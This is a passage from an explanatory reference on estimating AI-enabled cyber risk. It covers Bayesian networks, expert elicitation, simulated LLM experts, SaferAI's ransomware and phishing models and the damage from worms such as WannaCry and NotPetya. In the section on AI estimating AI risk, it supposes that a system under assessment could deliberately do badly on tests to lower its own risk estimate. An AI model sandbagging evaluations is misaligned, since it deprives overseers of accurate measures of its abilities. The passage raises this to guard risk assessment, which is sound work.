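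How much this helps depends on how closely the score tracks the ability that matters. If the score showed exactly which half of the five-step example the attacker was in, the analyst could multiply within each half, average the two results and get the correct 29.5%. Suppose instead that high and low scores are equally common, and that the shared factor favours the attacker 80% of the time after a high score and 20% of the time after a low one. Each step then has a 74% chance of success after a high score and a 26% chance after a low one. The same calculation now gives 11%, which is closer than the 3.1% from multiplying without the score but still well under half the correct figure.

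Some shared factors have nothing to do with AI. A company that neglects its software updates probably neglects its backups too. SaferAI reduces this kind of variation by fixing the attackers' grade and the target's level of security in each scenario. An analyst can also represent a shared factor, such as attacker skill, as a common parent, which is a node in the network that influences several steps. If the cause of the dependence is unclear, a copula can correlate the steps without specifying why they are related. SaferAI left copulas out to keep its models simple.

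SaferAI's simulation does preserve one other source of dependence by taking all the values in each trial from a single expert. If that expert expects AI to be very useful to attackers, that view shapes every step of the pathway. Picking a different expert for each step would mix optimists with pessimists and make extreme results look too rare. But the models still omit the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, even though Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people might try an attack that was more likely to work.

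Modelling every dependence separately is rarely practical. With *n* terms there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each new term can depend on every earlier one, so a pathway using all 14 of the original ATT&CK tactics has 91 pairs. Connecting those 14 steps to one common parent takes only 14 links, but it assumes that the parent explains all the dependence between them. Even that may not be worthwhile, because according to the workshop paper, the extra quantities can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them.

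### A network built around a threshold

SaferAI built its network only to estimate how often the whole attack succeeds. Its designers acknowledge that it can't give the chance of success at one tactic given success at another. They also didn't model how defenders might respond to AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general Bayesian network that includes defences as nodes.

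The analyst begins with a risk threshold, the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, rather than with a particular attack. In one sample threshold, AI changes attackers' methods so much that the methods outpace defences, or the threat landscape shifts rapidly or dramatically. The analyst breaks this statement into variables, gives each one a few possible states and draws arrows from causes to effects. In a phishing example, the variables include the attacking AI's command of language and the defender's email filters, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

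A smaller network with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 60% of phishing messages are convincing, and the company's filter is strong on 70% of its email accounts and weak on the rest. The chance that an employee opens a message depends on both:

| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Convincing message** | 10% | 50% |
| **Clumsy message** | 2% | 20% |

Weighting each cell by how often it occurs gives an overall chance of 16% that an employee opens a message. The analyst can also reason backward. If an employee has opened a message, the chance that the filter was weak rises from 30% to 71%, and the chance that the message was convincing rises from 60% to 82%. Putting a strong filter on every account would lower the overall chance to 6.8%.

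Jackson and colleagues prefer this approach to fault trees, which they find too static for AI systems that keep changing, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. Their objection to Monte Carlo simulation is doubtful, because SaferAI runs Monte Carlo simulations on a Bayesian network using expert estimates. Their appeal to other fields with few accidents to learn from is more convincing. Researchers have used Bayesian networks to study ship collisions, for instance, and chemical plants where a failure in one unit can cause failures in others.

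The first of the method's two built-in limits is that the arrows can't form a loop. Better filters lead attackers to write different messages, which may make the filters less effective, but a standard Bayesian network can't represent this feedback. An analyst can model it by adding a separate copy of each node for every month or year, but this requires many more estimates.

The second problem is the size of the probability tables, which grow exponentially with the number of parents. The example above has two parents with two states each, so it needs four probabilities. A node with five parents of four states each has 1,024 combinations to fill in, too many for any expert to estimate sensibly. SaferAI's OR rule avoids the problem because it needs only one probability per route, but it works only when the routes combine in that simple way.

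The proposal is also at an early stage. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative models, and they found no standard method for turning AI test results into the probabilities that a network needs. They accept that their sample threshold keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in companies' thresholds. Observers can tell whether someone opened an email, though that step is a long way from harm. But they could easily disagree about whether a shift had been "dramatic", so the threshold isn't yet an observable loss event.

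For now, SaferAI's design is probably the better starting point for estimating the yearly damage from a defined attack. A network with defence nodes is more promising for comparing safeguards or explaining why a risk has risen, provided it stays small enough that someone can fill in its tables.

### How finely to divide a pathway

Whichever structure analysts choose, they have to decide how finely to divide the pathway. Narrow steps are easier to think about than broad ones, and they show where a defence or an AI system would make the most difference. They are also easier to match with benchmarks, which mostly test narrow abilities.

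Splitting a step can make the estimate worse. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers will get into a network draws on everything they know about past break-ins, including methods they might not think to list. Suppose the true chance is 40%. If the analyst replaces that question with two specific routes, at 20% and 10%, the OR formula gives 28% because the model omits the other routes. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer narrow questions. If one pictures a quick raid and another an intrusion lasting months, multiplying their answers may give the probability of an attack that no one would carry out.

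Analysts can also count the same obstacle twice. Suppose antivirus software stops 40% of attempts. An analyst who counts it under both "run the malicious program" and "avoid detection" will multiply 60% by 60% and conclude that 36% of attempts get past it, when the correct figure is 60%. SaferAI therefore avoids adding a step that could fail only for a reason an earlier step already covers. It also leaves out steps that the attack doesn't strictly need.

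The steps most worth breaking down are those where failure is common and AI could plausibly help. In SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, attackers without useful AI have about an 80% chance of deploying the ransomware once they reach that stage. Even perfect AI help there could raise overall success by only a quarter, so a detailed breakdown would add little. Only about 30% of victims then pay, so the payment step leaves far more room for an increase.

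A low probability isn't enough to justify splitting a step, however. Murray and colleagues advise against it when data exist on the step's outcome but not on the mechanisms behind it. For example, records can show roughly how many victims pay a ransom, but they are much less likely to show whether a victim paid because the gang negotiated well or because the backups had failed. Splitting payment into those two causes would mean using guesses in place of a recorded rate.

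## Putting numbers on each term

The share of ransomware victims who pay is one of the few terms in SaferAI's models with a usable record. For most of the others, an analyst has to combine patchy data with expert judgement. SaferAI's researchers work in five stages:

1. Estimate each term for attackers without useful AI.
2. Choose a measurable indicator of AI ability.
3. Ask experts how each term would change as the indicator rises.
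4. Fit a probability distribution to each answer.
5. Simulate the total.

### The baseline

SaferAI splits threat event frequency into the number of groups carrying out an attack and the number of attempts each group makes per year, because AI could raise either. Its baseline figures come from police and government agencies, security companies and press reports.

For the scenario of ransomware against smaller companies, the researchers started with LockBit, a gang that rented its software to other criminals and once had a reported 193 of these affiliates. They assumed that the three largest such gangs had 150 affiliates each and that five others had 50 each, for a total of 700. They also assumed that about a third of these were ten-person groups with the right level of skill, then narrowed the count to groups that fitted the scenario. Their most likely value was 10 groups, with a 90% range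 of 1 to 40.

Even reported figures can differ widely. In the sources cited in Murray and colleagues' cyber report, LockBit took an average of about $53,000 per attack in the United States between 2020 and 2023, $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025. In another source, companies of the scenario's size paid an average of $330,000 in 2024. Some of the difference arises because the $53,000 average includes victims who paid nothing.

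Failed attacks are the biggest gap in the data. Criminals publicise only their successes, and companies can report only the attacks they notice, so analysts rarely know how many attempts were made and can't calculate a success rate. For many steps, the researchers gave a short justification with the warning "source material is weak". Much of their data was two or three years old. That suits a baseline without AI, but data on attacks made without AI will become harder to find as more attackers use it.

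An outside expert then reviewed each baseline model. To test the review, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model and the reasons given for them. They had warned the reviewer that some values might be false.

| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gain administrator's powers | 70% | 90% | A little high |
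| Collect the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer correctly judged whether each of the three numbers was too high or too low, which is encouraging. But a reviewer who calls 90% "a little high" might settle on 85%, well above the original 70%. The test also involved only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors, and it can't show that the original numbers were right.

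### Choosing an indicator of AI ability

Ideally, an analyst would measure uplift directly by having comparable groups attempt an attack step with and without AI. Such studies are expensive, apply only to the AI system tested, and can't be run with some attackers, such as a leading state's spies. SaferAI therefore uses benchmark scores as its key risk indicators, since researchers can run a benchmark cheaply on each new system.

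The team considered more than 20 cyber security benchmarks. It wanted realistic tasks that current AI couldn't all complete, a fixed scoring method and a way to rank the tasks by difficulty. Most candidates failed, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used another AI system to mark the answers. The team chose two:

- **Cybench** has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Its measure of difficulty is the time the fastest human team took to solve each one.
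- **BountyBench** has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in several ways, combined the rankings and had a human expert check a sample.

Each term in a risk model is paired with one of two benchmarks, generally Cybench for terms that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve breaking into working systems. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the experts had to infer from performance on technical tasks how well an AI system would help a gang frighten a victim into paying.

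A benchmark is also useful only for a limited time. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Once AI systems can complete every task, the benchmark can't measure further improvement, and the analyst has to find a harder one and question the experts again.

### Asking the experts

For each term, SaferAI picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts imagine an AI system that succeeds at a given task more than nine times in ten but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate the term for attackers who have that system.

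The estimates assume that attackers can use all of the system's abilities. If safeguards stop some attackers from doing so, the analyst needs a weighted average of the success rates with and without AI. Suppose a step succeeds 25% of the time without AI and 50% with it, and 40% of attackers get past the safeguards. The overall rate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%. SaferAI left this adjustment out because determined attackers could get past the safeguards of the time.

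The questioning follows the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the scenario and the baseline alone, makes a first set of estimates and writes down the reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's answers and talk through the largest disagreements with a facilitator.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately makes a second set of estimates, which may be the same as the first.
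4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second set mathematically.

The experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree by the end. In the Delphi method, on which IDEA is based, rounds of feedback traditionally continue until the answers converge.

For every estimate, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts asked for a 90% range often give one that is far too narrow, whereas here they choose a range first and then judge how likely it is to contain the true value. For example, an expert might give a lowest value of 30%, a highest value of 60%, a best guess of 40% and a confidence of 80%. If the analyst splits the remaining 20% evenly, there is a 10% chance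 that the true value is below 30% and a 10% chance that it is above 60%.

SaferAI first tried the protocol on a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts met online for two hours to estimate how often a criminal group would succeed in creating malicious software. They raised the baseline of 25% to 30–35% for the AI of early 2025 and to 40–65% for AI that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

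The full study covered one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies. SaferAI approached 43 cyber security experts and nine took part. With ten terms and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, or 200 numbers. The researchers reduced the work by skipping terms whose baseline was 85% or more, because AI could add little to them. Even so, the study took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

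The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the imagined AI became more capable, their disagreement over quantities grew, while that over probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no obvious ceiling. Whatever the cause, an analyst with limited time should probably spend more of it on the quantities.

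SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some were evidently much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

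### Fitting the distributions

The analyst next turns each expert's answers into a curve. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape:

- Most likely value = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2), when both parameters are above 1
- Mean = α / (α + β)

Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 20%, with 90% confidence that the true value is between 6% and 58%. A beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 5 fits this closely. Its most likely value is 20%, but its mean is about 29% because the range extends further above the best guess than below it. For three independent steps like this one, multiplying the best guesses gives 0.8%, while multiplying the means gives 2.3%. People tend to report the most likely value when asked for a best guess, so the earlier warning about multiplying best guesses applies to probabilities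 too.

For quantities, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*. With *m* as the most likely value, its mean is:

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If the number of gangs is at least 1, most likely 10 and at most 40, the mean is 13.5. SaferAI treats an expert's low and high values as percentiles rather than absolute limits, so its fitted curves extend somewhat beyond them.

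Because the mean depends on the whole range, it can fall even when the best guess rises. Suppose someone estimates that AI would increase the number of gangs from 10 to 12, with a range of 8 to 16. The mean is 12, below the baseline's 13.5, so AI appears to have reduced the number of gangs. In two of the nine scenarios SaferAI modeled, the estimated risk with the AI of late 2025 was below the baseline. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to estimates with narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. An analyst should compare the ranges as well as the best guesses before reporting that AI has lowered a risk.

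### Running the simulation

In each trial, the computer picks one expert at random, draws every value from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values to get an expected yearly loss.

SaferAI keeps each expert's answers together in each trial, which can change the result substantially. Suppose one expert thinks AI will triple the number of gangs, the attempts each gang makes and the damage per attack, while another expects no change in any of them. Taking all three answers from the same expert gives a 27-fold increase in half of the trials and no increase in the other half, for an average of 14-fold. Choosing an expert separately for each term gives the 27-fold increase in only one trial in eight, and the average falls to 8-fold.

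A drawback of this method is that one expert can dominate the average. If eight experts expect damage to double and a ninth expects it to rise a hundredfold, the mean increase is about 13-fold and the median is twofold. The results of SaferAI's human study were skewed in a similar way, with a mean above the middle half of the simulated values. A report on such a study should also give the median and show how much the mean depends on a single expert.

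SaferAI's simulation also covers less than the one for the invented company at the start of this reference, which drew the number of attacks in a particular year and the cost of each. SaferAI's experts estimated averages, so the resulting curve shows uncertainty about the average yearly loss but not the variation between good and bad years. To calculate the chance of a year with more than $1 billion in losses, an analyst would have to add draws for the number of attacks in a year and the cost of each. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate total risk where rare, enormous losses account for much of the average, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

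### Simulated experts

The other eight scenarios needed thousands of estimates, and eight weeks per scenario was too slow. SaferAI instead gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five written profiles, including those of a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and had it answer as each person. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the nine human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If estimates of the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were all 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. In SaferAI's comparison, the human experts' estimate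 of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one, which makes little sense because they were told that the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with two other language models. (Fritz is also a co-author of SaferAI's cyber report.) Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. The probabilities again came out close to the human ones, but the quantities did not. These are the median estimates for attackers with the most capable AI considered:

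| Term | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year from the human experts' estimates, 8,400 from GPT-5.1's and 158,000 from Claude Opus 4.1's. Simulated experts can therefore be less conservative than people, although SaferAI's comparison alone might suggest otherwise. The choice of language model can change the estimated number of attempts almost twentyfold, and the written reasons don't explain the gap. Both models' reasons include the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but the numbers attached to those limits are very different.

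Using several profiles does little to fix this. Lorenz and Fritz found that, initially, different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same profile on different models differed by 4.8. After a round of feedback, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Estimates from five profiles on one language model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

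The wording of one question caused a large disagreement between the human and simulated experts. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The human experts started from $550,000, as intended, but four of the five simulated experts on each language model started from about $165,000, which is 30% of that. The chance of payment was already a separate step in the pathway, so using $165,000 would have counted that chance twice. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. Because $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000, the same misreading might explain SaferAI's largest gap, although SaferAI used a different language model.

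The feedback round made this error worse in one case. The estimate from the only Claude Opus 4.1 profile that started with the intended reading fell from $575,000 to $275,000 after the summary showed it was an outlier. The same thing can happen in human panels, so a facilitator should find out why an outlier differs before showing the group an average.

### When AI estimates the risk from AI

SaferAI's procedure uses language models at several points. One ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and one described what an AI system able to solve each task could probably do. The simulated experts used those descriptions to estimate the risk. If language models systematically misjudge what a task requires, the same mistake can affect every stage, and the final estimates may look consistent because they share that mistake.

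A model's agreement with human experts is only modestly reassuring. In the pilot study of malicious software, two groups of experts gave estimates that differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, according to Lorenz and Fritz. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one group, so it must have been well away from the other, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

Lorenz and Fritz therefore also tested language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asked the models to predict it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by only about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. However, across the models tested, the true score fell within the stated range in just 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. These results support using language models for best guesses more than for uncertainty ranges.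 The tests also covered only benchmark scores, which are much easier to predict than how many criminals will take up ransomware.

A further problem arises if the system producing the estimate is the one under assessment. A developer has a commercial reason to prefer a low estimate for its own product and could choose whichever language model or wording produces one. In a loss-of-control scenario, the system could deliberately do badly on tests, which would lower its benchmark score and the risk estimate derived from it. At a minimum, the analyst should use language models from several developers, publish the wording of the questions and have people independently estimate the terms that affect the result most.

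### Asking for the total instead

This approach assumes that it is better to estimate each term separately than to estimate the total directly. One critic of SaferAI's approach thinks experts would be more accurate if the analyst described an AI system to them in detail and asked how much damage it would cause in a year. They could then account for effects the multiplication leaves out, such as more criminals adopting an attack once it becomes profitable, or companies improving their defences after heavy losses.

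The critic also argues that the modeller's structure hides disagreement between experts. Suppose two experts agree that there would be 100 attempts a year and that 5% would succeed. The model gives five successful attacks a year for both. But if asked directly how many attacks would succeed, one expert would have predicted 20 because early successes would attract more gangs, while the other would have predicted two because victims would fix the weakness quickly.

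SaferAI's researchers argue that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from. They add that experts interpret even narrow questions differently, and might imagine entirely different attacks if asked a broad one. The researchers accept that errors in combining the terms might cancel out the gain from asking easier questions. They haven't yet compared the two approaches, but would like to check their models against direct estimates.

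A direct estimate of the overall risk can be informative, but it doesn't show how much each term contributes. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several specified abilities. The survey result doesn't show whether the experts expected more people to try or a larger share of attempts to succeed, and the best safeguards might differ between those cases.

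Older experiments give decomposition some support. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 people either a whole problem or the same problem in parts. Those who worked through the parts made better judgements, especially on subjects they knew little about. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found a more limited benefit. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers but not on six others. In their own experiments, with 280 people and ten problems, it also helped when the answer was extreme and uncertain.

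Annual damage from AI-assisted attacks is extreme and uncertain, which favours SaferAI's method of estimating the parts separately. But *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the method, warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors. An expert who overestimates how useful AI is to criminals will probably overestimate every term, and the errors will compound.

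Splitting up a problem doesn't seem to cure overconfidence either. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports experiments in which advanced programming students estimated how long their projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' estimates, and dividing the projects into subtasks didn't change this.

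Research on software planning also gives the critic some indirect support. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, reviewed 16 studies and found that expert judgement was on average more accurate than formal models in ten of them. That comparison isn't quite the one in dispute, because SaferAI's models also rely heavily on expert judgement. The online review *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* is right that the evidence is thin. It also lists several writers who argue that multiplying a chain of probabilities consistently makes events look too unlikely.

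None of these studies tested a long chain of conditional steps against an adversary, so the dispute remains open. The critic is probably right that a direct estimate can include important effects that SaferAI's models omit, but a company can't use a single total to decide between better backups and security keys. Asking for both takes little extra work. An analyst can ask each expert for the total before the detailed questions, so that the details don't influence it, and then show the expert the total calculated from their detailed answers. If an expert's direct estimate is $200 million a year and their detailed answers imply $40 million, the analyst should ask what explains the $160 million difference. The expert might have included an attack route that the pathway omits, or might expect successful gangs to attract imitators, and the analyst can then add this to the model.

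## Cyberattacks: ransomware, computer worms and the power grid

There are more records of cyberattacks than of epidemics or loss of control, but the records become scarcer as the losses grow. Criminals constantly attack companies with ransomware. Worms that destroy data have caused more than $1 billion in damage only twice since 2009. No cyberattack on a power grid has caused a thousandth of the disruption that a $100 billion attack would require. Researchers have analysed all three, so we can see how the estimates change as evidence becomes scarcer.

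### What SaferAI's nine models found

Murray and colleagues ran each of SaferAI's nine models with attackers who had no useful AI, attackers who had the best AI of October 2025, and attackers who had an AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks. The October 2025 AI had solved only 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks, but with its help the expected yearly loss rose above the baseline in seven scenarios. Estimated losses were significantly higher still with an AI that could complete every task.

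Phishing by amateurs increased the most. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and research the recipients. Otherwise, in the models, AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse.

Risk can rise because attacks become more frequent, more likely to succeed or more damaging. In the scenario where attackers steal data using bought passwords, the AI of late 2025 didn't raise the chance of success. Total risk still rose, and the number of attacks grew more than in almost any other scenario. A test of whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would have missed the increase in risk.

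To compare the terms, the researchers divided each term's average with AI by its average without AI, which gives its gain. They then used logarithms, because gains that multiply together have logarithms that add:

Contribution of a term = ln(its gain) ÷ sum of the absolute values of ln(gain) for all four terms

Suppose AI doubles the number of gangs, increases each gang's attempts by half, doubles the chance of success and leaves the damage per attack unchanged. Total risk rises sixfold. The number of gangs and the chance of success each contribute about 39% of the increase, and the attempts per gang contribute about 23%. A term that falls gets a negative score. If the number of gangs quadruples while the attempts per gang halve, total risk doubles and the scores are 67% and −33%. The scores show the direction and relative size of each term's change, but not how much total risk changed.

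No single term dominated across the nine scenarios. A term that accounted for most of the increase in one scenario was often insignificant in another, or even fell. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected that extra attempts would attract the police and strain the attackers' infrastructure. Better data on any one term would leave most of the uncertainty in the totals, since all four terms contributed about equally to it.

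The obstacles also changed with the AI's ability. For sabotage of large infrastructure sites, the simulated experts thought the AI of late 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). They expected an AI that had mastered both benchmarks to overcome that obstacle, so the chance of success rose. An analyst who extrapolated smoothly from the first result would have missed the jump.

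Results from the paired scenarios were mixed on whether AI helps attackers move to bigger targets. More gangs attacked small companies as AI improved, but the number attacking large companies hardly changed. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew faster for large sites than for small ones, while the number of successful attacks grew more slowly.

Estimated risk fell below the baseline in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. This is partly because the ranges were narrower than the baseline's. The simulated experts also argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is unconvincing because an intelligence agency can stop using a tool that gets in its way. The decreases are probably artefacts. The narrower ranges also lowered individual terms in several other scenarios, so some of the seven increases may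 be understated.

An analyst also cannot add up the nine results to get the total risk from cybercrime. The scenario about brokers who sell access to other criminals includes the cost of ransomware attacks that use the stolen passwords, which overlaps with the ransomware scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and suggest using them to compare risks and see whether those risks are rising or falling.

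### Inputs that are now out of date

The middle level in SaferAI's risk models is now more than a year old. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) write that the AI models of 2025 were good at finding software flaws but weak at exploiting them. They report that AI became much better at developing exploits in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The simulated experts' main reason for expecting AI to give little help with large infrastructure attacks therefore no longer holds. An analyst using SaferAI's risk models today should probably start from the highest level.

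SaferAI also assumed that attackers had access to the full capabilities of the best AI. When Halstead and Righetti wrote in July 2026, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. The best AI available to criminals was no longer the best AI in existence, so the weighted average that SaferAI left out of its models has become more important.

Criminals' tactics have changed too. The Cl0p gang was once known for encrypting and stealing its victims' files, but Murray and colleagues note that it increasingly only steals them. Good backups let a company recover encrypted files, but they don't stop a gang from publishing stolen ones. If its attackers made the same change, the invented company that found backups a better purchase than security keys might find that the keys were the better purchase.

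### The hard step in building a worm

SaferAI expresses uplift as a multiple of the baseline, which doesn't work when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers sabotaging a uranium plant. Nobody attempts this now, so there are no attacks for AI to multiply. Worms pose nearly the same problem, because most people who might want to release a worm can't build one.

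A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti, of the research non-profit GovAI, studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Their two main cases are WannaCry, which North Korea released in May 2017, and NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine the following month. They argue that developing what they call an "elite exploit" is much harder than the rest of the work. Such an exploit needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive control of the computer and works on software running on more than 10 million systems.

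The events of 2017 were close to a natural experiment. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked several elite exploits it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). WannaCry and NotPetya both used the leaked tools and appeared within about ten weeks of their release. The dataset Halstead and Righetti used contains no other major worm after 2008.

The price of elite exploits also suggests that very few individual hackers can produce one. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for each, and that price would collapse if even a small share of the world's individual hackers could supply them.

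Many more people seem willing to launch a major cyberattack than able to. Individuals released many worms between 1998 and 2005, when defences were weaker, and one, ILOVEYOU, infected around 50 million computers. Most of those worms didn't destroy data, though, so they are better evidence that people will cause disruption than that people will destroy data on a huge scale.

There is also evidence that the rest of the work isn't easy. After the leak, anyone could download the exploits, yet no lone hacker produced a worm as damaging as WannaCry before most users had installed Microsoft's fix. WannaCry contained serious errors, even though state hackers wrote it. An AI that helped only with exploits might leave many amateurs unable to write a worm, but Halstead and Righetti point out that an AI good at writing exploits would probably be good at writing worms too.

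A preliminary analysis used a language model to search a Google database of previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited, for evidence of who can already do this. The search found around four elite exploits between 2020 and 2024 and around five in 2025 alone. All of them came from the United States and its allies, commercial spyware companies or one prize-winning independent researcher. The analysis doesn't establish whether AI contributed to the increase, but it found no sign that ordinary criminals had the ability by then.

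### What a worm costs

Published estimates of the cost of past worms are very unreliable. One dataset lists $65 billion for the SoBig worm of 2003 and $67 billion for MyDoom in 2004, with no method given for either figure. Speakers and sources at a congressional hearing in 2003 put SoBig's cost at between $500 million and $30 billion. One source puts the cost of the Melissa worm at more than $1 billion, while the man who released it agreed in his plea deal to a figure of more than $80 million. Halstead and Righetti did not use these estimates and based their analysis on the two attacks of 2017 instead.

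Halstead and Righetti found one academic estimate for NotPetya with a stated method, by Crosignani and colleagues in 2023. It adds $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies to a $7.3 billion fall in revenue among businesses that depended on them. The total could be too high, because rivals may have picked up some of the lost sales. It could also be too low, because it leaves out every Ukrainian company even though Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections. A cruder calculation from a Ukrainian minister's claim gives $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry. The costliest incident in a US government review of other large cyberattacks, a theft of federal personnel records, cost $760 million.

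Both worms could have done far more harm. WannaCry contained a kill switch that a researcher triggered after about seven hours, and the Russian hackers had designed NotPetya to damage only Ukraine. Estimating the worst case is difficult, however, as the different methods show:

| Method | Implied damage |
|---|---|
| Let WannaCry keep doubling every 1.2 hours for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
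| Apply NotPetya's claimed share of Ukraine's GDP to the world | $408 billion |
| Replace 5% of the world's computers | $25 billion |
| Use three scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The first method assumes that defenders never react and that every infection costs the same. The third contains an error, because replacing 100 million computers at the stated $500 each would cost $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti give most weight to the Lloyd's scenarios and use about $150 billion as an upper bound for a worm released today, when defences are better than in 2017. They give the lower bound as $10 billion in one part of their report and $1 billion in another.

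### Rebuilding the worm estimate

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes and estimate three terms. Capability is the chance that attackers in a class could build the worm within a year. It combines developing the exploit with doing the rest of the work. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release a worm if able to. Damage is the cost of the first major attack. Capability and willingness multiply to give each class's chance of attacking. The chance of an attack from any class follows from the OR rule:

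P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

These are their own median estimates without further improvements in AI. The last column multiplies the three before it.

| Attackers | Can develop exploit | Can do the rest | At least one willing | Chance of attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.01% |
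| Teams of ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |
| **Any class** | | | | **4.2%** |

The geometric mean of $10 billion and $150 billion is about $39 billion. Multiplying by 4.2% gives an expected loss of about $1.6 billion a year. With the lower bound of $1 billion, the geometric mean falls to about $12 billion and the expected loss to about $500 million a year. These figures only approximate those of Halstead and Righetti, who simulated the full ranges instead of multiplying medians, but they show how much the lower bound matters.

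As a rough check on the 4.2%, two major attacks between 2009 and 2025 imply a rate of about 13% a year, about three times as high. But two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and both followed a leak that may not happen again.

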